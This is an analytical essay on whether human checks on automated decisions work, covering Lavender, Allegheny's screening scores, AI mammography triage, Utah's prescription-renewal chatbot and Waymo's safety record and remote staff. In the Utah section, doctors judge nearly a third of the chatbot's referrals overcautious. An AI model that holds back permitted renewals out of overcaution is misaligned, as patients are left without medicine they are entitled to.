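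### Twenty seconds per target

During the war in Gaza, an Israeli intelligence officer described spending 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported this in April 2024, after interviewing six intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. By the officers' account, the software had learned what known militants had in common and rated how likely other people in Gaza were to be militants. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. They said the army had checked a sample and judged the system about 90% accurate.

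The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The records that could show which account is right are secret.

If the officers' account is right, reviewing all 37,000 people would have taken about 206 hours, and roughly 3,700 of them would have been on the list by mistake. Checking that a target was male could catch cases where the software had wrongly picked a woman, but it could not distinguish a militant from a male police officer or aid worker. Officers would have caught almost none of those errors, however carefully they listened or looked.

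### Screeners who disagreed with the score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a statistical model since 2016 to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A worker takes the call, looks up the family in county records and sees a risk score from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years. The worker then recommends whether to investigate. The county investigates reports with the highest scores unless a supervisor approves an override.

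For some time after the launch, a software fault fed incorrect data into the model, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers had seen with the correct ones. Workers' decisions followed the scores more closely after the tool arrived, so they did take notice of it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

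They could do this because they had heard the allegation, which the model did not use, and could read the family's history themselves. A low score would look odd beside a long record of earlier reports.

The study shows that workers departed more often from miscalculated scores, not that each departure was right for the child. Even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction. The workers also missed some of the miscalculated scores. But they were ordinary staff making real decisions, and nobody had warned them to expect a test.

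### What the better checkers had

The cases differ in how much time the checker had, whether they could consult anything besides the machine's output, whether they could reject that output, and whether they had a reason to examine it.

| Checker | Time for each case | Information besides the output | Power to refuse | Reason to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's doctors | About a second | Patient files, unopened | Yes, on paper | Weak, as scorecards tracked speed |
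| Michigan's investigators | Not published | Often the same quarterly wages | Yes, within the agency's rules | Probably weak, as the agency's consultants thought staff too reluctant to find fraud |
| Detectives with a face match | Often days or weeks | Alibis and other evidence, often unused | Yes | Weak once they had a suspect |
| Opposing lawyers | Days or weeks | The court records | They could ask the judge to reject it | Strong, as an error could win the case |
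| Allegheny's call workers | Enough to take the call and read records | The allegation and the family's history | Yes, sometimes with approval | Strong, as they had to make a recommendation themselves |

Checkers need time, but the detectives' case shows that time isn't enough. The detectives could have spent an afternoon finding out where Kimberlee Williams had been, but they spent it comparing two photographs that were bound to look alike. Checkers don't need complete freedom to refuse, since Allegheny's workers sometimes had to ask a supervisor. Michigan's consultants proposed the same arrangement for examiners who disagreed with the software. It might have worked there too if the examiners had also talked to claimants and seen their weekly wages.

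Independent information made the most consistent difference to human review. The doctor who overturned van Terheyden's refusal read his record, and the Michigan agency corrected some findings just by reaching the claimant. But checkers need to be given this information or be motivated enough to look for it. Allegheny's workers heard the allegation before they decided anything, whereas the detectives would have had to look for evidence against their own suspect.

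These cases overrepresent failures, because journalists and lawyers look for disasters and a clerk who corrects a wrong finding seldom makes the news. Allegheny's success came to light only because a software fault created something like an experiment. The cases therefore can't show how often human review fails, but they do show that a signature, a policy and a qualified reviewer are not enough to make it work.

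### Does checking mean doing the work again?

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review faces a deeper problem when police use language models. A narrow tool, such as a face matcher, produces a score, and the officer adds knowledge the tool lacks without having to check how it reached the score. A general-purpose language model instead writes the analysis the officer would have written, such as a summary of a case file. To find an error in it, the officer must either already know the correct analysis, in which case the system wasn't needed, or work it out, which is the work the system was meant to save. On this view, a police force saves time only to the extent that it relaxes the check.

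Their contrast is too favourable to narrow tools, because a sensible division of labour doesn't ensure that people do their part. In face matching, officers are supposed to add outside knowledge, but in the known wrongful arrests they often didn't.

Checking an answer often takes less effort than finding it, but the argument also assumes that they take about the same. Finding the two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes most people several minutes, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds. Reading a licence plate is easier still. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) describes a couple in Arkansas whom police detained at gunpoint, with their six-week-old baby in the car, because a camera had misread their plate. The officers realised the mistake within minutes, and could have checked the plate beforehand with almost no effort.

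Legal research includes both kinds of task. Suppose a lawyer would need 25 hours to research a brief, and a language model produces one with 30 citations. Hicks describes a free tool that checks whether a cited case exists. Checking all 30 at ten seconds each would take five minutes. Reading enough of each case to see whether it supports the point might take 15 minutes per case, or seven and a half hours in total. The lawyer would still save more than 17 hours. But if the model left out the client's best argument, the brief wouldn't show the omission, and finding it could take most of the original 25 hours.

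Relins and Birks are therefore right about omissions and about how an analysis weighs the evidence, but wrong about claims that cite something the reader can look up. A police summary that gives a page number for every statement is much quicker to verify than one that doesn't, but somebody still has to read the file to learn what the summary left out. Quick checks cover only what they were designed to cover, and Relins and Birks also cite research in which computer code that passed its automatic tests was often still unfit for use.

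Doing the work twice can also be useful, since comparing two independent analyses can reveal mistakes in either. The police force saves no time, but it may get a better analysis, which could be worthwhile before deciding whether to charge someone with murder. A sample audit that redoes only one summary in ten would save most of the time, but it would leave the other nine unchecked.

Choosing which summaries to check isn't easy. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary that looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is in danger.

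Quick checks may also be losing their value as the models improve. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that a US appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models cited real cases but sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to give up. Looking up citations exposes invented ones in seconds, but it takes a lawyer who knows the client's case to notice a needless concession.

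## Medicine: withdrawing the human reader in stages

The organisations in the last section kept their reviewers but often gave them little chance to find mistakes. Some medical programmes are instead removing reviewers in stages and measuring the results. In European breast screening, researchers have tested a move from two human readers to one, and a company is now allowed to sell software that clears some images without a human reader. In Utah, a chatbot renews prescriptions under a doctor's supervision, which the state plans to relax in steps.

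### From two readers to one

When two radiologists read each mammogram independently, one can catch a cancer the other missed. But Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, point out that this doubles the work, even though the vast majority of examinations are normal. Programmes are also inviting more age groups, and many regions have too few breast radiologists.

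A programme can't count its missed cancers straight away, because women with clear results go home without further tests. Researchers instead count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some of these tumours were visible on the mammogram and others grew later, so even perfect readers wouldn't prevent all interval cancers.

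*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported this measure for the MASAI trial, which enrolled 105,934 women. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations with risk scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. This cut-off was less cautious than the 7 used at Linköping.

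| | One or two radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (mostly tumours over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The investigators aimed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse, and decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI (roughly 82 women versus 93), with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

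The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is harder to interpret. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. Screening found about 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and, judging by the sensitivity figure, about 5.0 without it. But the AI group had about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found after the follow-up period, or never. Finding a slow-growing tumour early can save a woman's life, but it can also lead to treatment she did not need. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* quotes Kristina Lång, the study's corresponding author, who expects later screening rounds with the same women to clarify the long-term benefits and risks.

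Reading work fell by 44%. If two radiologists normally read every mammogram, that leaves about 1.12 readings per woman, so almost nine in ten women had one reader instead of two. A person still read every image. Jessie Gommers, the study's first author, said the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI. The results are good evidence that a programme can drop the second reader for most women, but they don't show what would happen without the first reader, who may have caught cancers that the software scored low.

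### From one reader to none

Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study that used 30,724 past examinations to estimate the effect of reducing human reading further. Sending only the examinations that the software rated high-risk to a radiologist would have cut human readings by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers the programme had found. A 70% cut from two readings per examination leaves an average of about 0.6, so at least four in ten examinations would have had no human reader.

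At MASAI's detection rate, 2.7% of cancers is about two missed for every 10,000 women screened, while radiologists would do 14,000 fewer readings. At the Swedish estimate of €2.70 a reading, the programme would save about €38,000 before paying for the software. This is a poor trade if money is the only gain, but a better one if the radiologists use the time to screen women who would otherwise wait. The estimate of missed cancers leaves out any that the software would have found and the radiologists missed.

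On 2 September 2026, Vara announced European certification for software that can report a mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the certificate covers organised screening and excludes women with symptoms. The software may close only the cases it classifies as clearly normal. It refers the others, and at least one radiologist must read each of them.

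Removing normal images could help radiologists read the rest more accurately. Suppose screening finds 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and the software clears 60% of the women without clearing anyone who has one of those cancers. Radiologists would then see a cancer in about one examination in 60, instead of one in 150. Some evidence suggests that people miss targets more often when the targets are rare, so radiologists might miss fewer cancers if they saw them more often.

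Vara attributes the certification largely to its monitoring system, ATMON, which tracks changes in equipment, the software's daily performance, and the rates at which a site recalls women and finds cancer. If any of these moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the whole site to full human reading. Vara compares this to an autopilot handing control back to the pilots. Air France flight 447 crashed after such a handover, but radiologists at these sites would still read the suspicious images every day and would have far longer than a few seconds to take over.

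ATMON should be good at detecting a sudden fault, such as a new scanner that makes the software clear far more women than usual. A small rise in missed cancers is harder to detect. A site that screens 20,000 women a year at the rate above finds about 134 cancers. If the software wrongly cleared 5% of those, the site would find about seven fewer, and chance alone often moves the yearly count by more than that. The missed cancers would show up later as interval cancers.

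PRAIM, the largest published study behind the product, tested a different arrangement, in which radiologists still read every mammogram twice. It covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites, and screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The Next Web reasonably concludes that this difference in arrangement doesn't make the certification unsound, but that screening programmes should keep it in mind.

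No screening programme has to adopt the software, and Vara did not expect any to do so immediately. Screening guidelines had no rules for it at launch because no similar product had existed before. The AI Act's human oversight duty will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, so programmes have time to run a trial in which some women's images actually go unread by a human.

Other specialties automated earlier. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR to check photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a clinician interpreting the result. In the 900-patient trial behind that decision, it detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. It is used in primary care clinics, where many patients would not otherwise have had an eye specialist examine their retinas. In 2022 the Lithuanian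 company Oxipit obtained a European certificate for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays on its own when it finds nothing abnormal. Like Vara's product, it leaves the difficult images to radiologists.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can arrange for the state to suspend certain rules while a company tests an AI product. Its first medical agreement was with Doctronic, whose chatbot began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, both sides signed in October 2025.

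A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The chatbot checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and overdue blood tests. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

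The original list had 192 drugs, from vitamins and hay fever tablets to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. Two have since come off it: flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

Doctronic argues in its proposal that automating prescription renewals would improve access to care. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and patients who cannot get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. The company adds that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the chatbot's questions may be more thorough than the check they replace.

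The agreement sets out three phases.

| Phase | Cases | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement requires doctors to review every case in phase two and allows sampling only in phase three, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two. The doctor's review comes later in phase two than in phase one, so a patient may already have taken the drug by the time the doctor finds a mistake. The delay may not matter for a vitamin, but it could for a blood thinner if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer.

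The state has since made phase one longer. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If the groups match the nine drug classes in the original list, doctors will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. The change is sensible because 250 renewals, mostly of cholesterol and blood pressure tablets, would reveal very little about blood thinners. However, 250 is still a small number for detecting a rare harm.

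A pharmacist also handles every renewal. The agreement requires each renewal to be labelled as coming from an AI system, and the pharmacist can send it to one of Doctronic's doctors. So a limited human check remains even in phase three. The pharmacist can spot a conflict with another prescription but may not know about a recent illness.

### The first five months

Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026. The figures below restate its percentages for 1,000 requests.

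| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The chatbot recommended renewal | 720 |
| and the first doctor agreed (91%) | 655 |
| and the first doctor wanted more information (9%) | 65 |
| The chatbot passed the case to a doctor | 280 |
| and the doctor agreed (69%) | 193 |
| and the doctor thought it overcautious (31%) | 87 |

When the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of the 720 recommended renewals, at least one doctor approved, which leaves about 22 that neither approved. This count is generous because only disputed cases got a second opinion, so the approval rate could rise but not fall. A second doctor would probably have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first approved.

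The second doctor sided with the chatbot in about two-thirds of the disputes, so the doctors often disagreed about what a safe renewal requires. Similarly, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is good evidence that the chatbot was about as strict as a typical reviewer, but agreement doesn't show that either was right.

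Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, and the company has an interest in reaching the next phase. The physicians also judged each renewal from the information the chatbot had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, a doctor reading the record might see nothing wrong. The state has begun an independent review, which should address the conflict of interest. To find missing information, however, the new reviewers would have to contact some patients or examine their other medical records.

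After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between the chatbot and its doctors as no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system, though the office thinks its safeguards make harm to ordinary users much less likely. The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The lack of incidents is reassuring about the process as a whole, but it is weaker evidence of how the chatbot would perform alone, because a doctor had approved every renewal.

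The chatbot may also change between phases. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If the chatbot approved the 87 requests in the table that doctors thought it had held back unnecessarily, patients would get their drugs sooner. But it might also then approve some of the 193 it was right to hold back, and the 91% agreement rate was measured before any such change. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state's office wrote that it was not in a hurry to reduce overcaution. The article also cites a warning from Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, that companies may face less scrutiny over later changes than they did at the start.

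### The medical board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the programme only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, eleven members asked the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects or started a drug that interacts with the old one. Without reassessment, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

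For *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) interviewed the board's chair, Alan Smith. Speaking for himself, Smith said that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds their medical history or situation has changed. He was especially worried about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding.

The state refused to suspend the programme. Officials replied the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that the pilot therefore already met the normal standard of care. They added that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and they invited the board to review the data and future proposals.

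This reply deals with phase one, but the board objected mainly to renewals without a doctor's decision, which come in later phases. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote to the board about those phases in June. It opposed autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe, and wanted the chatbot tested on whether it misses important problems as well as whether it agrees with doctors. It also pointed out that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

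Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI, told Perrone that the resistance comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have a financial stake, but a blood thinner is still dangerous for a patient with an ulcer. A stronger reply would be that doctors also renew drugs without seeing patients, and that a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. To decide between these arguments, researchers would need to compare bleeds and lapses in treatment among patients who used the chatbot and similar patients who used an ordinary clinic.

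Liability was another concern. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. Utah now bars companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or prove that they can pay claims themselves.

A licensed doctor's name also appears on every renewal, even if the doctor has not seen it. The office describes this doctor as accountable for the order and says the licensing standards for such doctors are unchanged. But under Doctronic's agreement, the state will not enforce several rules on professional conduct against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. This is fair to a doctor who had no part in the decision and avoids making the doctor a moral crumple zone, and patients can still sue the company.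 But it also makes the name on the prescription weak evidence that a human reviewed it.

### Where the pilots stood in December 2026

Seven months after launch, Doctronic's doctors were still approving every renewal. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets the conditions for leaving phase one but does not report that any group of drugs has met them. Doctronic's original term ran to October 2026. To continue beyond it, Doctronic needed a new decision from the office, which can grant up to two 12-month extensions.

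The state has also authorised other companies. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported in April that Legion Health's agreement covers a small set of psychiatric drugs. August AI also has a renewal pilot. Nolla Health goes further, since its software is allowed to diagnose mild acne and recommend a new prescription for a cream or gel. Expect Fitness has permission to assess patients and give them physiotherapy exercises. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. In its slides, the state asked the medical board for help with about 40 more proposals.

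Some of the newer agreements set clearer tests than Doctronic's, which lists what the company must measure but gives no pass mark.

| Pilot | Review before a prescription goes out | Agreement needed before that review ends |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | One doctor, for 250 prescriptions in each drug group | No figure in the original agreement |
| Legion Health | One doctor, for the first 250 requests | Over 98% |
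| Nolla Health | Two independent doctors, for an initial period | At least 95%, and no missed case that the software should have blocked |

Legion's figures come from the Utah Department of Commerce, which also requires over 99% agreement when doctors review the next 1,000 requests afterwards. Doctronic's early results would have failed Legion's first test, whether we count the 91% approved by the first doctor or the 97% approved by at least one of two. The comparison is rough because the drugs differ and Legion's software must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania. Still, it is hard to see why the standard for blood thinners should be less explicit than the one for antidepressants.

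The medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office, and third-party evaluators will vet new proposals. The FDA has not authorised any AI chatbot and, according to Perrone, plans to leave the field largely alone. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for medical AI.

For pilots that diagnose and treat, such as Nolla's, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors must then resume reviewing every case. This resembles how ATMON returns a site to its radiologists, but someone first has to connect the harm to the software. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to report harm from a renewal only if it learns of the harm. A hospital treating a patient for internal bleeding may not know that a chatbot renewed the patient's blood thinner, and the agreement does not require the hospital to tell Doctronic.

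## How much evidence is needed before the checker is removed

Utah's pilot lets each group of drugs leave advance review after 250 prescriptions, if the state's AI office approves. Suppose the doctors found nothing wrong with any of the 250. The chatbot might never make a mistake, or it might make one occasionally and have been lucky so far. If it gets a share *p* of renewals wrong and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies:

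**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

**p ≈ 3/n**

This is the rule of three. For 250 clean cases the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%, so the chatbot could still be getting 1 in 100 renewals wrong. It takes 3,000 clean cases to show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, and 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.9% for 250 cases.

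The rule also assumes that somebody would recognise any failure. If the reviewing doctor notices only half of the chatbot's mistakes, 250 apparently clean cases show only that the error rate is below 2.4%. The cases reviewed must also resemble the ones that come later.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, its cars would have to drive this far without killing anyone:

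**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles**

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough.

No real fleet avoids every crash, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars must drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. That takes about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years. Safer cars would take even longer because they would have fewer deaths per mile.

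*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such mileage models rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula above. Kalra and Paddock used the bell curve for the 8.8 billion figure, but 96 deaths are enough for it to be reasonably accurate.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, a self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven almost that far. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles in five American cities without a human driver on board, according to Waymo's safety figures. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

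| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% fewer |

Waymo has to report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. Waymo compares these crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes on the same kinds of road in the same counties, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Both sets include crashes that were somebody else's fault. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes aren't reported to the police, and raises the human figure to account for them. Without that correction, its cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

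More than half of the 1,024 expected injury crashes come from San Francisco, where the adjusted human rate is over three times the rate in Phoenix. Even if the adjustment were too generous to Waymo and the true San Francisco rate were half as high, the overall reduction would still be about three-quarters.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a similar gap over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. Companies had been reporting incidents as trivial as scraping the underside of a car on a driveway, so the researchers counted only crashes they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people,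 according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and Austin had too few crashes to judge. The other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for them.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets where they have driven, but it doesn't yet cover deaths. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles would include about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to detect a difference in deaths, and it counts them together with serious injuries. At its early 2026 pace of about four million miles a week, Waymo would take 42 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles needed for a precise estimate, though its fleet is growing.

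Waymo's figures also leave out freeways, where it has driven too little to compare, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts complain the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

Simulation can provide some of the missing evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a reconstruction can only test crashes that people have already had, and the software might cause other kinds.

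### Dangerous driving that causes no crash

Crash counts can also miss dangerous behaviour. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 after Texas officials said the cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. None of the incidents in the recall filing involved a collision, so they did not raise Waymo's crash rate, though a child could easily have been crossing.

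The recall was a software update, and it didn't fully work. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that the cars went on passing buses. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix, stating that most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). The update may still have made the cars pass buses less often, because by then they had driven for nearly a year with it and for only about three months of that school year without it.

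Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over two other faults. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

### What the remote staff do

Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help when they meet something confusing, and can accept or reject the answer. The staff don't watch the cars continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of them were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that some American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, though Waymo says they have done so only in training.

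Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars request human help. A US senator asked seven companies, and all seven refused to answer, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The truck company Aurora replied only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo's staffing does limit how much time people can spend helping. With 70 people on duty at all times, staff work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo gave about 400,000 rides a week, so staff could spend at most 1.8 minutes per ride on average, whether on many short requests or a few long ones.

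This help is a form of referral, not a check on each decision. The car has to steer and brake without anyone's approval because, at 30 miles an hour, it travels about four metres in the time a signal takes to reach an American operator and return, not counting the time the operator needs to look at the picture. Referral also has its usual weakness, since nothing prompts the car to request help when it misclassifies a blocked lane as open.

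The human checker can also make the mistake. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent an operator in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The operator answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. Every company had told Markey's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office reasonably doubts this after the Austin incident.

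In another case, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica while braking from 17 miles an hour, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that after the collision, a remote operator helped by calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb. Waymo's safety record therefore reflects both the software and the remote staff, and doesn't show how the cars would do without remote help.

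### Why evidence weakens after people leave

Waymo can keep measuring injuries with no one at the wheel because crashes are hard to miss. Errors in most high-stakes judgements are harder to spot. When radiologists read every mammogram, the hospital can see which cancers the software would have missed. When the software clears a mammogram alone, the hospital has no record of the right answer until the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. If the number of known errors then falls, the software may have improved, or the hospital may be finding fewer of its errors.

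The software may change before the labels arrive. Strictly, the rule of three applies to one version of a system, so each update restarts the count. At four million miles a week, Waymo would need to keep its software unchanged for 69 weeks to reach 275 million miles on a single version. It instead pools the miles from all versions, arguing that most are recent and that splitting them would leave too few to analyse. Pooling is sensible if updates mostly make the cars safer, but an update that introduced a rare fault last month would barely change a total built up over years.

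New places have a similar effect. By August 2026 Waymo was putting cars in 15 American cities, where they kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The safety figures come from only five of those cities and exclude freeways, where the closed-lane fault appeared.

### What an audit could detect

Random audits can supply some of the missing labels, but how much they reveal depends on the numbers. Suppose 20 sites each screen 20,000 women a year, the software clears 60% of the mammograms, and screening would normally find 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women. Suppose also that a radiologist reads a random tenth of the cleared mammograms and spots 80% of the cancers in them.

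| Over one year, at all 20 sites | Software wrongly clears 5% of the cancers | Software wrongly clears 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Women cleared | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Cancers among them | 134 | 268 |
| Cancers in the audited tenth | About 13 | About 27 |
| Cancers the auditor finds | About 11 | About 21 |

If the programme raises an alarm at 18 or more misses, it has about an 80% chance of detecting that the miss rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, and about a 3% chance of a false alarm. At the Swedish price of €2.70 a reading, the 24,000 readings cost about €65,000, and the other 216,000 mammograms go unread.

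The same audit would reveal very little about any one site. At a site with a miss rate of 5%, an auditor would find no missed cancers in more than half of all years, and a site with a miss rate of 10% would look much the same. Sampling more heavily after a site buys a new scanner would help. But some of the sample should stay random, because the software can be wrong about mammograms that nobody suspected.

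Auditors may also lose concentration, since only about one in 1,800 of the cleared mammograms contains a cancer. The programme could mix these mammograms unmarked into the 160,000 that radiologists read anyway, so they can't tell which ones the software has cleared.

Having people read the same cases as the software gives more information than an audit, but it costs more. Before removing the human checker, a hospital can run the software on every case without showing radiologists its answers, then compare those answers with the radiologists' decisions. After the checker is removed, the hospital can keep full human reading at a few randomly chosen clinics as a comparison group, which also keeps radiologists in practice.

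Neither method catches a cancer that the software and the radiologist both miss. To find those cancers, a programme can match the women it cleared against a cancer register. A register covers every woman and doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the scan, but it has the same delay and ambiguity as any count of interval cancers. Researchers could fill a gap in Utah the same way, by matching prescription renewals with hospital admissions for bleeding.

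Monitoring is useful only if somebody acts on it. If monitoring like Vara's led all 20 sites in the example to go back to full human reading, radiologists would need about 8,300 hours a year to read the 240,000 cleared mammograms once, at the Swedish pace of 29 an hour. A programme that had let those radiologists go could not replace them immediately, so programmes would have to keep some spare capacity or delay women's results.

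### When experts disagree about the right answer

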